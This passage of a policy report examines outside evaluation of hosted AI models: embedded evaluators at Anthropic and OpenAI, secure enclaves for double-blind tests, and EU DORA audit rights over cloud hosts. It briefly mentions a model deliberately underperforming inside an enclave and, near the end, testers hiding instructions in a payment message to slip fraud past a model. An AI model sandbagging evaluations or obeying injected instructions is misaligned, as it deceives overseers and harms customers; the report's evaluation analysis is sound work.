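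How much these gaps matter depends on the danger. Both arrangements focus on models that might act against their developer. This is most worrying inside the company, where a model may write code and help train its successor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that catastrophic harm of this kind is more likely to come from internal use than from customers' use. If that is right, an evaluator inside Anthropic can reach most of the important evidence, though not the physical machines when a cloud company owns them.

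The argument doesn't apply to ordinary service failures. In the pharmacy example, an evaluator inside Alder could look up which version of the model Alder delivered, and perhaps read complaints that Cedar had passed on. The evaluator might then find a likely cause sooner than an outsider could, but would still need Cedar's settings to confirm it.

### Standards for embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluation has no settled standard, as OpenAI says, but evaluators have proposed conditions for outside testing in general. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in its AEF-1 standard. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. According to Reuters, METR promised that its report on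 Anthropic would describe the scope and limits of its work.

Apollo's terms satisfy the request for openness fairly well, since Apollo can list the questions it could not assess and explain the effect of redactions. They support private interviews less well, because an employee with concerns about a project may not want to raise them if the assessor has to tell the company.

Brundage and colleagues' January 2026 paper on auditing proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much auditors must take on trust. AAL-1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. From AAL-2 upward, auditors should be developing the statistical signatures described earlier. AAL-3 requires stronger verification than AAL-2, and AAL-4 requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

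OpenAI's fixed-term assessments are closest to AAL-1, although some of the access is deep. METR's continuing presence at Anthropic resembles the higher levels in duration. But METR relies on Anthropic's laptops and internal tools, so it would have trouble ruling out deliberate concealment. As the companies have described them, neither arrangement includes a check that the model under study is the one customers use on a cloud platform.

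The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, says that access should fit the purpose of an assessment. OpenAI follows the same principle when it offers access "based on what each evaluation needs". This limits the exposure of secrets and works well when everyone knows in advance what the evaluator is looking for. It is less suitable for finding unknown problems, because the company must decide which records are relevant before anyone has seen what is in them. The transcripts that Anthropic overlooked are an example of this problem.

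### Team size, independence and voluntary terms

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects the six-person team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. Krell notes that large banks, by contrast, have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

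The numbers support this concern. In its wider search for incidents, Anthropic's first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed more closely. Six people each reading 100 transcripts a day, 250 days a year, would need about 61 years to read them all. They could sample the transcripts, or use AI to search them as Anthropic did, but the Hugging Face investigators found that kind of AI help unreliable. A small team can still do valuable work if it focuses on a few claims, as the single METR employee did with Anthropic's monitoring system. Krell, too, would rather have the six evaluators than none, and wants their number to grow as the models become more capable.

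SE Gyges, writing a month before the arrangement began, objected more broadly that METR is too close to Anthropic and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre with some of them. A financial auditor with similar ties might have to withdraw from the audit.

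METR's finances are more reassuring. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it does not need Anthropic's money, though it does use access and computing credits that AI companies provide. In November, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast AI was speeding up the company's research. That is some evidence of independent judgement, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement after a finding it disliked.

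Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest, because it sells services built on Claude and formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025. Faculty's work is to include model evaluations, adversarial tests and checks on whether models behave as intended. Accenture is very large and would survive without Anthropic, but a harsh report could hurt sales for both companies, so this partnership fits poorly with Anthropic's own demand for independence. Anthropic says its partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited access. Anthropic could reduce the conflict by limiting Faculty to technical tests that an evaluator without such ties can repeat.

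The same concern applies to Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Thezvi compares its role to contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well help OpenAI make its models safer, but its work deserves less weight as an independent check.

Both developers choose their evaluators and can end the agreements, though a law could change this. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers of the most advanced models to engage external evaluators and to disclose results, risks and incidents. Such a requirement would stop a developer from dismissing every evaluator, but the developer might still be able to choose a sympathetic one.

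### The White House deadlines

The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, companies agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. OpenAI said its November agreements support that commitment.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, under deadlines the White House announced on 3 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they know exactly what the auditors should check, so the first contracts should allow for changes in scope.

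Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six, although both host other companies' models. METR lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted assessments of risks from the most advanced models, and both Amazon and Microsoft have published policies on the safety of such models. But those assessments and policies cover the companies' work as developers, and would not necessarily let an auditor see how Bedrock or Foundry runs a model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

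Google is covered and also hosts Claude on Google Cloud. An auditor of Google's internal controls could in principle examine that service too, including the logs and settings that Anthropic can't see. Whether this happens depends on the January standards and the contract Google signs. If the auditor looks only at Google's own Gemini models, nobody will have audited Google's copy of Claude, even though Anthropic and Google will both have outside auditors.

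## Research interfaces and secure hardware for deeper access

An evaluator who works inside a developer's offices can see a great deal, but the developer can also see much of what the evaluator does, and few outsiders will get this kind of access. Developers won't hand over their weights to other evaluators, who may not want to hand over their tests either. Two technologies could help. A research interface lets an evaluator study a model's internals while the weights stay on the host's machines. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, can run a secret test on a secret model without revealing the test to the developer or the model to the evaluator.

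### What each side needs to hide

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) define the mutual privacy problem using four sets. P_M is what the developer wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the developer. P_E is what the evaluator wants to hide from the developer, and R_M is what the developer needs from the evaluator. The problem arises when P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty, meaning that each side needs something the other wants to keep secret.

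| | Wants to hide | Needs from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, architecture, training methods and data, exact model version, details of safeguards | Assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed limits and protects what it sees |
| Evaluator | Test questions, methods and scoring | Exact model version, a version without safeguards, token probabilities, internals, information about training |

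Evaluators have good reasons to keep their test questions secret. If the questions end up in a model's training data, its score no longer shows how it handles new problems. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons can also be dangerous in themselves.

A developer that knows an evaluation's method can prepare for it even without seeing the questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected the US emissions test from signs such as their speed and the position of the steering wheel, and cut back their emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout, so it wouldn't need to detect the test.

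A developer can promise not to log an evaluator's questions, but the evaluator has no way to check. The creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning test therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions rather than their fully private set.

Keeping an evaluator's methods secret from the developer can also make problems harder to find. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather have the developer give evaluators more access and information, even if the evaluators spend time rediscovering things the developer already knows. That seems right when the evaluator is checking the developer's claims, but less so when both sides just want to find a fault quickly.

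The definition includes only two parties, but a hosted model adds a third, the cloud host. The host's machines process both the weights and the questions, so an evaluator using Bedrock that hides its questions from Anthropic still has to send them to AWS.

### Experiments on weights that stay with the host

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes its activations to the next. With a research interface, the evaluator sends the host a short program along with a prompt. The program might save the activations of layer 20, or change them so that the evaluator can see how the answer differs. The host runs the program and returns the values the evaluator asked for.

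The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service led from Northeastern University, lets researchers run remote experiments on the internals of open-weight models. Researchers write the experiments with a software library called NNsight, and the service runs them on its own machines. This is very useful for people who can't afford the hardware for a large model. The service shows that such experiments are practical, but it provides little evidence about how safely a developer could offer them for a closed model, because anyone can download the models it hosts and it has no secret weights to protect.

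A useful interface must provide at least token probabilities, activations that the evaluator can read and change, and a reliable label for the version under test. Bucknall and colleagues suggest the label could be an arbitrary code, which would let evaluators compare versions without learning anything else about them.

Token probabilities alone can make results much more precise. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of choosing the right answer to each of 200 multiple-choice questions. An evaluator who collects one answer per question gets a score with a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, while one who can read the probabilities gets 80% directly. Information about training can also change what a result means. GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams, is less impressive if the training data contained many similar drawings.

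The same information can expose trade secrets. Token probabilities can reveal the width of a model's internal layers, and activations reveal more of its design. Bucknall and colleagues think that legal agreements could deal with the first risk and that software might one day recognise the pattern of queries needed to extract such details.

A limit on outgoing data also helps, but it has to allow for the size of the activations. A hypothetical model with 70 billion weights of 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB, so copying the weights through an interface limited to 1 GB a day would take 140 days. If the model has 80 layers and produces 8,000 activations per layer for each token, a single 1,000-token prompt yields 640 million activations, or 1.28 GB at 2 bytes each, which exceeds the daily limit. The evaluator would have to analyse the activations on the host's machines and take away only the results,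 such as one score per prompt.

Running the evaluator's program on the developer's servers protects the developer, but it also lets the developer read the program. An earlier OpenMined proposal for a flexible interface required the developer to see and approve all the audit code. Casper and colleagues' proposals for white-box access without releasing the weights also keep the work on the developer's servers, where the developer could watch it.

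On a cloud platform, the evaluator also needs the service's operator to install the interface. Anthropic could add one to its own servers, but AWS would have to add it to Bedrock. Like other tests that alter a model, tests through the interface would probably run on a separate copy, and someone would have to check that the copy matches the live service.

### The security risks of each kind of access

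Developers fear that outside access could lead to theft and other harms. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of risk. Someone could steal the model, learn enough about its training to build a similar one, tamper with it, or find ways around its safeguards. Sensitive material could leak by accident, an attacker could steal an evaluator's login details, or access could continue after the evaluation ends. The paper comes from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, and draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts.

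It rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. The table shows some of these ratings, with a dash where there is none.

| Access to | Theft of the model | Tampering | Getting around safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Internals, reading only | High | – | Medium | High | – |
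| Internals, with changes | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Machines and serving software | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. The ratings also describe the danger of a type of access, not the extra danger of giving it to an evaluator. For instance, queries get a high rating for getting around safeguards, but every paying customer can already send them. Google, which has an interest in how much access evaluators get, supported the project. The paper covers only closed models and leaves out access by regulators.

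One of its examples is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta distributed the model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A research interface would have made this leak much less likely, because the researchers would never have had a copy.

Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access their test requires, with login details that expire automatically. They also want developers and evaluators to agree on how quickly an evaluator must report a dangerous ability. They use the AL1 to AL3 levels to describe depth of access, but they place the system prompt and the model's full written reasoning in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1. The same label can therefore mean different access in different papers.

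The plan assigns the technical protections to the developer and most of the rest to the developer and evaluator together, but it gives hosts no role of their own. This is a serious omission for rented servers, because the paper describes infrastructure access as the hardest kind to detect and revoke. In the earlier example, Alder could close an evaluator's account on its own software, but only Birch could cancel a pass to the data centre.

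Some of the recommendations also conflict with the evaluator's need for privacy. A developer that reviews session logs and query patterns will learn a lot about the test. Hurel and colleagues list secure enclaves among the protections against theft and accidental exposure, and BSA suggested secure environments to the European Commission as an alternative to handing over weights. Enclaves could also hide the test from the developer.

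### How an enclave runs a secret test

An enclave encrypts everything it holds in memory, so that even the company operating the machine can't read it. Before sending anything secret, though, the developer and the evaluator need to know what software the enclave is running. They find out through remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware. The designs in *Double Blind Evals* and in Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, differ in detail but follow roughly the same steps:

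1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates, so that anyone can recognise a genuine chip's signature.
2. As the enclave starts, it measures its software by taking a hash of each layer before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash.
3. The enclave creates a new public key and a matching private key. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and the public key.
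4. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on. The report also has to include a random number they have just supplied, which rules out an old report.
5. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the weights and the evaluator encrypts the test, in such a way that only this enclave can open them.
6. The enclave decrypts both in its protected memory, runs the test and releases only the agreed result. It then shuts down and erases its memory.

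A matching hash in step 4 shows which file the enclave is running, but not what the file does. The two sides can inspect the source code if it is public, but they also need to know that the file came from that code. The best solution is a reproducible build, where anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file, and therefore the same hash.

In Schnabl and colleagues' version, the enclave also signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the test questions to the result, and publishes it in a public log. If someone later replaces a question, the hash of the question set changes and the old statement no longer applies. Readers can therefore confirm that the developer and the evaluator are referring to the same test without seeing the test itself.

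The code may be secret too. A developer may not want to show how its model runs, and an evaluator may not want to show how it scores answers, but neither wants to approve a program it can't read. *Double Blind Evals* proposes that each side black out the sensitive parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator doesn't learn the model's design, but knows that the hidden code can't copy the test questions and send them to the developer.

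### The trials from 2024 to 2026

The nonprofit OpenMined develops PySyft, software that lets organisations run computations on each other's private data. In 2024 it tried this method with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the test, which was deliberately small. It used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. The test ran in an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud.

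The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, preparing and approving the computation. The evaluator could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer of a closed model would probably not accept. Trask and colleagues suggested NNsight as one way to hide the architecture in future.

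Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge measured the costs more carefully in 2025. They ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in an AWS enclave and tested it with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The model ran on a CPU because that type of enclave couldn't use a GPU.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
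| Ordinary processor, with enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Most of the slowdown came from running the model without a GPU. The enclave itself made the model only about 10% slower, but it more than doubled the cost because it needed a larger rented machine. Compared with the GPU, the enclave was about 110 times slower and 48 times more expensive. The 21.7-fold extra cost given in the paper's introduction compares the GPU with the ordinary processor without an enclave. An evaluation of 5 million tokens would take about a month and cost $290 in this enclave, compared with 7 hours and $6 on the GPU.

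The limited memory also affected the result. The compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower than the full-precision model did on the GPU, partly because it had less room for text. A certificate for the compressed model would have been genuine, but it would not have reliably shown how well the full-precision model performs.

Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which should remove most of this overhead. OpenMined's papers report a slowdown of less than 5%, but the figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chips. Schnabl and colleagues were more cautious and thought a production system might still cost about five times as much as ordinary GPU use.

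In 2026 Google tried the method on one of its closed models. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the trial on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was one of Google's smaller and older ones, and it ran in an enclave on a single H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts on harmful content in the local context.

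According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. This was an advance on 2024, when both sides had used only public material. *Double Blind Evals* shows that the arrangement can work, but it doesn't report Gemini's scores or measure how much the arrangement slowed the evaluation.

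Google's several roles also weakened the protection. An enclave's security depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not working together against the user. In this trial, Google was both the cloud company and the developer, from whom the evaluators most wanted to hide their prompts. Some of Google's code for running Gemini was too difficult to rewrite in a form that outsiders could inspect, so AVERI had to accept it without seeing it. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues, half of whom are affiliated with Google, disclose all of these weaknesses and plan to address them. A trial on another company's cloud, with an independent verifier, would be more convincing.

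Both tests were also essentially black-box, because the evaluators sent prompts and examined the answers. The enclave gave them more privacy but no deeper access. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that would provide both. The evaluator could record and change activations inside the enclave, while other software limited and monitored the data that left it. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

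The largest models remain a problem because they need many GPUs. Even if each GPU encrypts its memory, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about the model's design. Trask and colleagues name GPU clusters as their next step, although they think legal agreements and code review now delay such evaluations more than computing costs do.

### Trusting the chip or the mathematics

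Everyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the chip's maker. The chip's lowest-level software is usually secret, and researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in enclaves from several makers. The signed report identifies the software version, so users can refuse an enclave with a known flaw, but not one with a flaw nobody has reported.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' enclaves, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose each of three enclaves independently has a 2% chance of being insecure. An attacker can forge all three results only if all three enclaves are insecure, which has a probability of 0.0008%. But a thief needs only one insecure enclave to steal the weights or the test questions, and the chance that at least one is insecure is about 5.9%.

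A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a particular secret model produced a particular result. Anyone can check it without seeing the model or trusting a chip maker. However, Schnabl and colleagues describe one leading system for producing these proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their enclave, which was about 110 times slower than a GPU. The auditing proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed also assumed that the developer could see the whole test, so they protected the model but not the test. For now, enclaves are the more realistic choice for large models.

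### What an attestation proves

An attestation from a secure enclave is good evidence that particular weights and software ran on genuine hardware and produced a particular result. It is much stronger evidence than a statistical comparison of answers, which a dishonest host may be able to defeat. But it can't show that the test was good. An enclave would certify a perfect score on 200 easy questions just as it would on 200 hard ones, and a model can still deliberately underperform inside an enclave.

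Attestation also can't show that software works properly. During Anthropic's 2025 faults, it could have confirmed that a server was running the code Anthropic had chosen, even though that code contained a bug.

A certificate for a test also doesn't show what customers get, because the live service may run different weights on other machines. Showing that requires running the service in an enclave as well. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the customer's enclave loads a model only if its hash matches the one in the audit certificate, and each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the audit result. Parts of this already exist commercially. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Confidential AI Inferencing service runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy that names the approved versions of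 the model, the serving software and the system prompt. Including the system prompt brings the attestation closer to a functional definition of the service.

In the earlier example, Alder could have an evaluator test its model in an enclave and publish the hash of the weights. Cedar could then serve its licensed copy from another enclave, and the pharmacy chain's software could check the hash whenever it connected. If Cedar switched to an older version, the next check would fail, and nobody would have to send hundreds of questions to detect the change.

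If Cedar openly used a compressed copy, the hash would also differ, even if the answers were nearly as good. Schnabl and colleagues allow for this by having an enclave do the compression and certify which original the copy came from. Somebody would still have to test how the copy behaves. None of these certificates would cover the pharmacy's own prompt and product database unless the pharmacy ran its part of the assistant in an enclave too.

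## How EU financial supervisors gained access to cloud companies

European banks run payments, lending and record-keeping on other companies' machines, so their supervisors, like evaluators of hosted AI models, need access to systems that a third party hosts. The EU addressed this with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022). It has applied since 17 January 2025 and covers banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. It concerns the security and reliability of computer services in general, not AI in particular.

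Under DORA, a bank remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations when another company runs its systems. Meeting them was difficult, according to the recitals, because cloud companies sell standard services to many kinds of customers, and banks often couldn't negotiate terms that met their supervisors' requirements. Even banks with contractual audit rights had trouble enforcing them. Many contracts also made it hard to monitor subcontractors.

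Financial companies reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29% of them began with an outside supplier, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two-thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption. But a failure at one cloud host can affect many firms at once, as a Google Cloud outage did for several hours in October 2026.

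### Audit rights in the bank's contract

The first way supervisors can gain access to the host's machines is through the bank's contract. Article 30 requires every contract for technology services to describe the service and name the regions or countries where the supplier provides it and processes data. The supplier must give notice before changing these locations and cooperate fully with the bank's supervisors.

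The rules are stricter for "critical or important functions", roughly those whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. For these, the contract must give the bank, any auditor it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They may copy important documents on site, and the supplier's own policies or other contracts must not restrict these rights.

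If an audit would affect other customers' rights, the bank and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance instead of unrestricted access. For example, the bank might read the records of who accessed its own data and let an independent auditor check the shared parts of the system. In a question to EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, one submitter still called the "unrestricted" wording "very troublesome" because the law on communication services is also strict.

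A bank must also be able to end a contract that prevents its supervisor from supervising it effectively. Cloud companies therefore have a commercial reason to accept audits, since a company that refuses can't properly serve any EU bank's critical functions.

### Pooled audits and certificates

Individual visits would become unmanageable. The EU has about 22,000 financial companies, and if only 1% of them each spent one day a year auditing the same host, the host would have 220 days of audits a year.

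DORA therefore allows several banks to share auditors. Delegated Regulation 2024/1773, which contains the European Commission's detailed rules on these contracts, also lets a bank use certificates from outside bodies and audit reports that the supplier provides, but it can't rely on these documents alone indefinitely. The bank has to check that they cover the systems it uses, and it keeps the right to carry out its own audit. For example, AWS's own certificates would not be enough for a bank that used Claude Platform on AWS.

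Banks can also pool their security tests. Supervisors select certain institutions to undergo "threat-led penetration testing", normally at least once every three years. Testers imitate real attackers and try to break into live systems. The host must take part if it supports the functions under test. If separate tests could harm its other customers, the host can instead hire an outside tester for a joint test on behalf of several banks. One of the banks directs the test, which reduces the risk that the host will influence the tester it hired.

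### Direct oversight of critical companies

The second route is designation, which doesn't depend on a bank's contract. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, can designate a technology company as critical to the financial sector. They consider how much damage its failure would cause, which institutions rely on it and how easily those institutions could replace it. They also count indirect reliance through subcontractors.

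One of the three authorities becomes the company's Lead Overseer. It can demand information, examine records, question the company's representatives and enter its premises. Inspections must cover all relevant systems, networks, devices and data that are used for, or contribute to, services to financial companies. This comes close to defining the inspected system by its function. The EU's AI rules do not require the host to give this kind of access.

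A designated company that refuses information or an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million in total. The AI Act's maximum fine for a developer of the same size would be €3 billion.

A company can reject the overseer's recommendations without facing the penalties. It has 60 days to agree to follow them or explain why it won't, and the overseer can publicly name it if its explanation is inadequate. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. The overseer can therefore compel access itself, but can force a change only through the company's customers.

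### Inspections outside the EU

If a company from outside the EU is designated as critical, it must have an EU subsidiary within 12 months for EU financial companies to keep using it. But it doesn't have to move its data centres to the EU, so the machines an inspector needs may be elsewhere.

The overseer must first try to get what it needs from the subsidiary or from premises in the EU. It can inspect a site outside the EU only if it considers the visit necessary, the visit directly concerns services to EU financial companies, the cloud company consents, and the foreign authority does not object. If the visit can't go ahead, the overseer works from the evidence it has and records what it could not check.

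The consent requirement is a serious weakness, since most of the largest cloud companies are American. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that EU regulators' control over cloud companies could still be limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. If a host processed a bank's AI requests in both Ireland and Virginia, the overseer could order an inspection of the Irish site but would need permission to inspect the American one.

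The ESAs have made the procedure for inspecting British sites more predictable through a non-binding agreement with the UK's financial regulators, described in Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight*. The ESAs normally give three to six weeks' notice of an inspection, and the UK side tries to reply within 15 business days when both sides have designated the company. The company must still consent.

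### The first year of oversight

On 18 November 2025, the ESAs published their first list of critical companies, which has 19 entries. It includes AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. The list also includes data-centre operators, network companies and suppliers of specialised financial technology (Morgan Lewis, *DORA*, 2025).

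The ESAs found these companies through the registers in which financial companies must list all their technology contracts (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025)). They then assessed how critical each supplier was and gave those they planned to designate a chance to respond.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) is Lead Overseer for all 19, according to the ESAs' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). By the end of 2025, the authorities had set up joint examination teams and drafted plans for 2026. They scheduled the first full oversight cycle for that year.

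There is little public evidence of the results. In July 2026, PwC Legal noted that the authorities had taken no enforcement action against any of the companies. According to Legal 500's *The Joint Committee Of The ESAs Publish Their 2027 Priorities* (2026), the ESAs' programme for 2027 includes more examinations and follow-up of "any recommendations issued in 2026". DORA doesn't require the overseer to publish its recommendations, so outsiders can't easily tell whether inspectors found anything that the companies' own certificates had missed.

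Supervisors still check banks directly. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, published its priorities for 2027–29 in November 2026. They include a targeted review of how much banks depend on cloud companies and more inspections of how banks manage their suppliers. According to Libnanews' *Banks*, the review will focus on whether a bank can keep its critical functions running, or restore them, if a supplier fails.

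### What supervisors have said about AI models

On 31 July 2026, the ESAs issued a statement on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that the ESAs asked financial companies to strengthen their defences and attack detection, but created no new legal duties for AI suppliers. The statement will still affect suppliers, because banks will ask them more questions about security, governance and subcontractors, and DORA already requires banks to include audit and inspection rights in their contracts.

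Supervisors also expect AI developers to come under direct oversight. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that on 2 December 2026 the list still included no company that works only on AI, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future. DORA lets companies apply for designation. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI company to join the list "sooner rather than later".

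The designation criteria may change first. In 2027 the Commission will ask the ESAs for advice on a review of DORA that includes the rules for designation, according to Mondaq's *ESMA Published Its Work Programme For 2027*. ESMA, the securities markets authority, also plans to consider AI models with strong hacking abilities in its oversight.

These statements mainly describe AI as a tool for attackers or a service that might fail. Those risks give supervisors good reason to check a bank's backups and security patches, but less reason to check whether a model gives customers biased advice.

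### A bank that uses a closed model

Suppose a bank uses Alder's closed model on Cedar's cloud platform to decide which payments to hold for fraud checks. The bank's contract is with Cedar. Fraud checks on payments are probably a critical or important function, in which case DORA requires the contract to include full audit rights. It probably wouldn't require them if the bank used the model only to draft advertisements.

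DORA doesn't mention model weights or activations, so some of the answers in the table are interpretations.

| What the bank wants to examine | Who holds it | Whether the bank's audit rights cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre security and backups | Cedar | Yes, with alternatives where other customers are affected |
| Logs of the bank's own requests | Cedar | Yes, if Cedar keeps them |
| Model version, filters and serving settings | Cedar | Probably, as parts of the service |
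| Weights and activations | Cedar, under Alder's licence | Unclear |
| Training data and internal test results | Alder | No, unless Alder has agreed |

The fourth row would cause the most argument. Article 30 doesn't allow a supplier's other contracts to impede an audit, and the bank could argue that Alder's licence is one of them. Cedar would reply that the weights are Alder's trade secret and that a bank doesn't need them to check whether a service is secure and reliable. In an ordinary security audit, Cedar has the stronger case. But it couldn't easily rely on the exception for other customers, because Alder is its supplier.

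Suppose the model normally holds 10 of every 1,000 legitimate payments, and one morning it starts holding 60. The bank's auditor could ask Cedar what had changed. If Cedar had altered a filter overnight, the auditor might find the cause without Alder's help. If Cedar had installed a new version of Alder's model, the auditor could establish when the problem began, and the bank could ask for the old version back. But only Alder could search its training records for the reason.

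The bank's rights against Alder, if any, depend partly on who operates the service. If the host runs the developer's model, as on Amazon Bedrock, the developer looks more like a software supplier than a subcontractor. A bank has a much better argument for auditing a developer that operates the service itself, as Anthropic does in Microsoft Foundry. DORA requires banks to consider whether long chains of subcontractors would stop them monitoring a service, but that duty alone doesn't give them a right to enter a subcontractor's offices.

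If Cedar were on the critical list, direct oversight would also let the EBA demand Cedar's contract with Alder and inspect the systems that run the model for banks. Unless Alder was also on the list, the EBA could interview Alder's staff only with their consent and couldn't order an inspection of its premises.

### What AI evaluators could borrow

DORA shows that a law can give supervisors direct access to a host. BSA wanted the Commission to have such access when an AI evaluation needs a host's machines. DORA also weakens the argument that machines shared by many customers can't be audited. For example, Cedar could set up one separate deployment of Alder's model, and the bank, the pharmacy chain and other customers could jointly appoint an evaluator to test it.

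The registers may be just as useful, because a supervisor can't inspect a host it doesn't know about, and businesses' use of AI models is often hard to track. If companies in sensitive fields had to record which model they used, which company ran it and where, a regulator could find every host that had run a faulty version.

For critical functions, DORA requires contracts to set precise performance targets and to make the supplier report developments that could materially affect its service. A bank could add a limit on wrongly held payments, measured weekly with the same test set, and require notice of any new model version. Ordinary customers on standard platform terms usually have too little bargaining power to insist on such terms.

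The penetration tests come closest to an AI evaluation. Testers could hide instructions in a payment message and see whether the model lets a fraudulent transfer through. They would test the live service, with the bank's prompt and Cedar's filters in place, and Cedar would have to cooperate. But testing every three years is far too infrequent for a model that may change several times a year.

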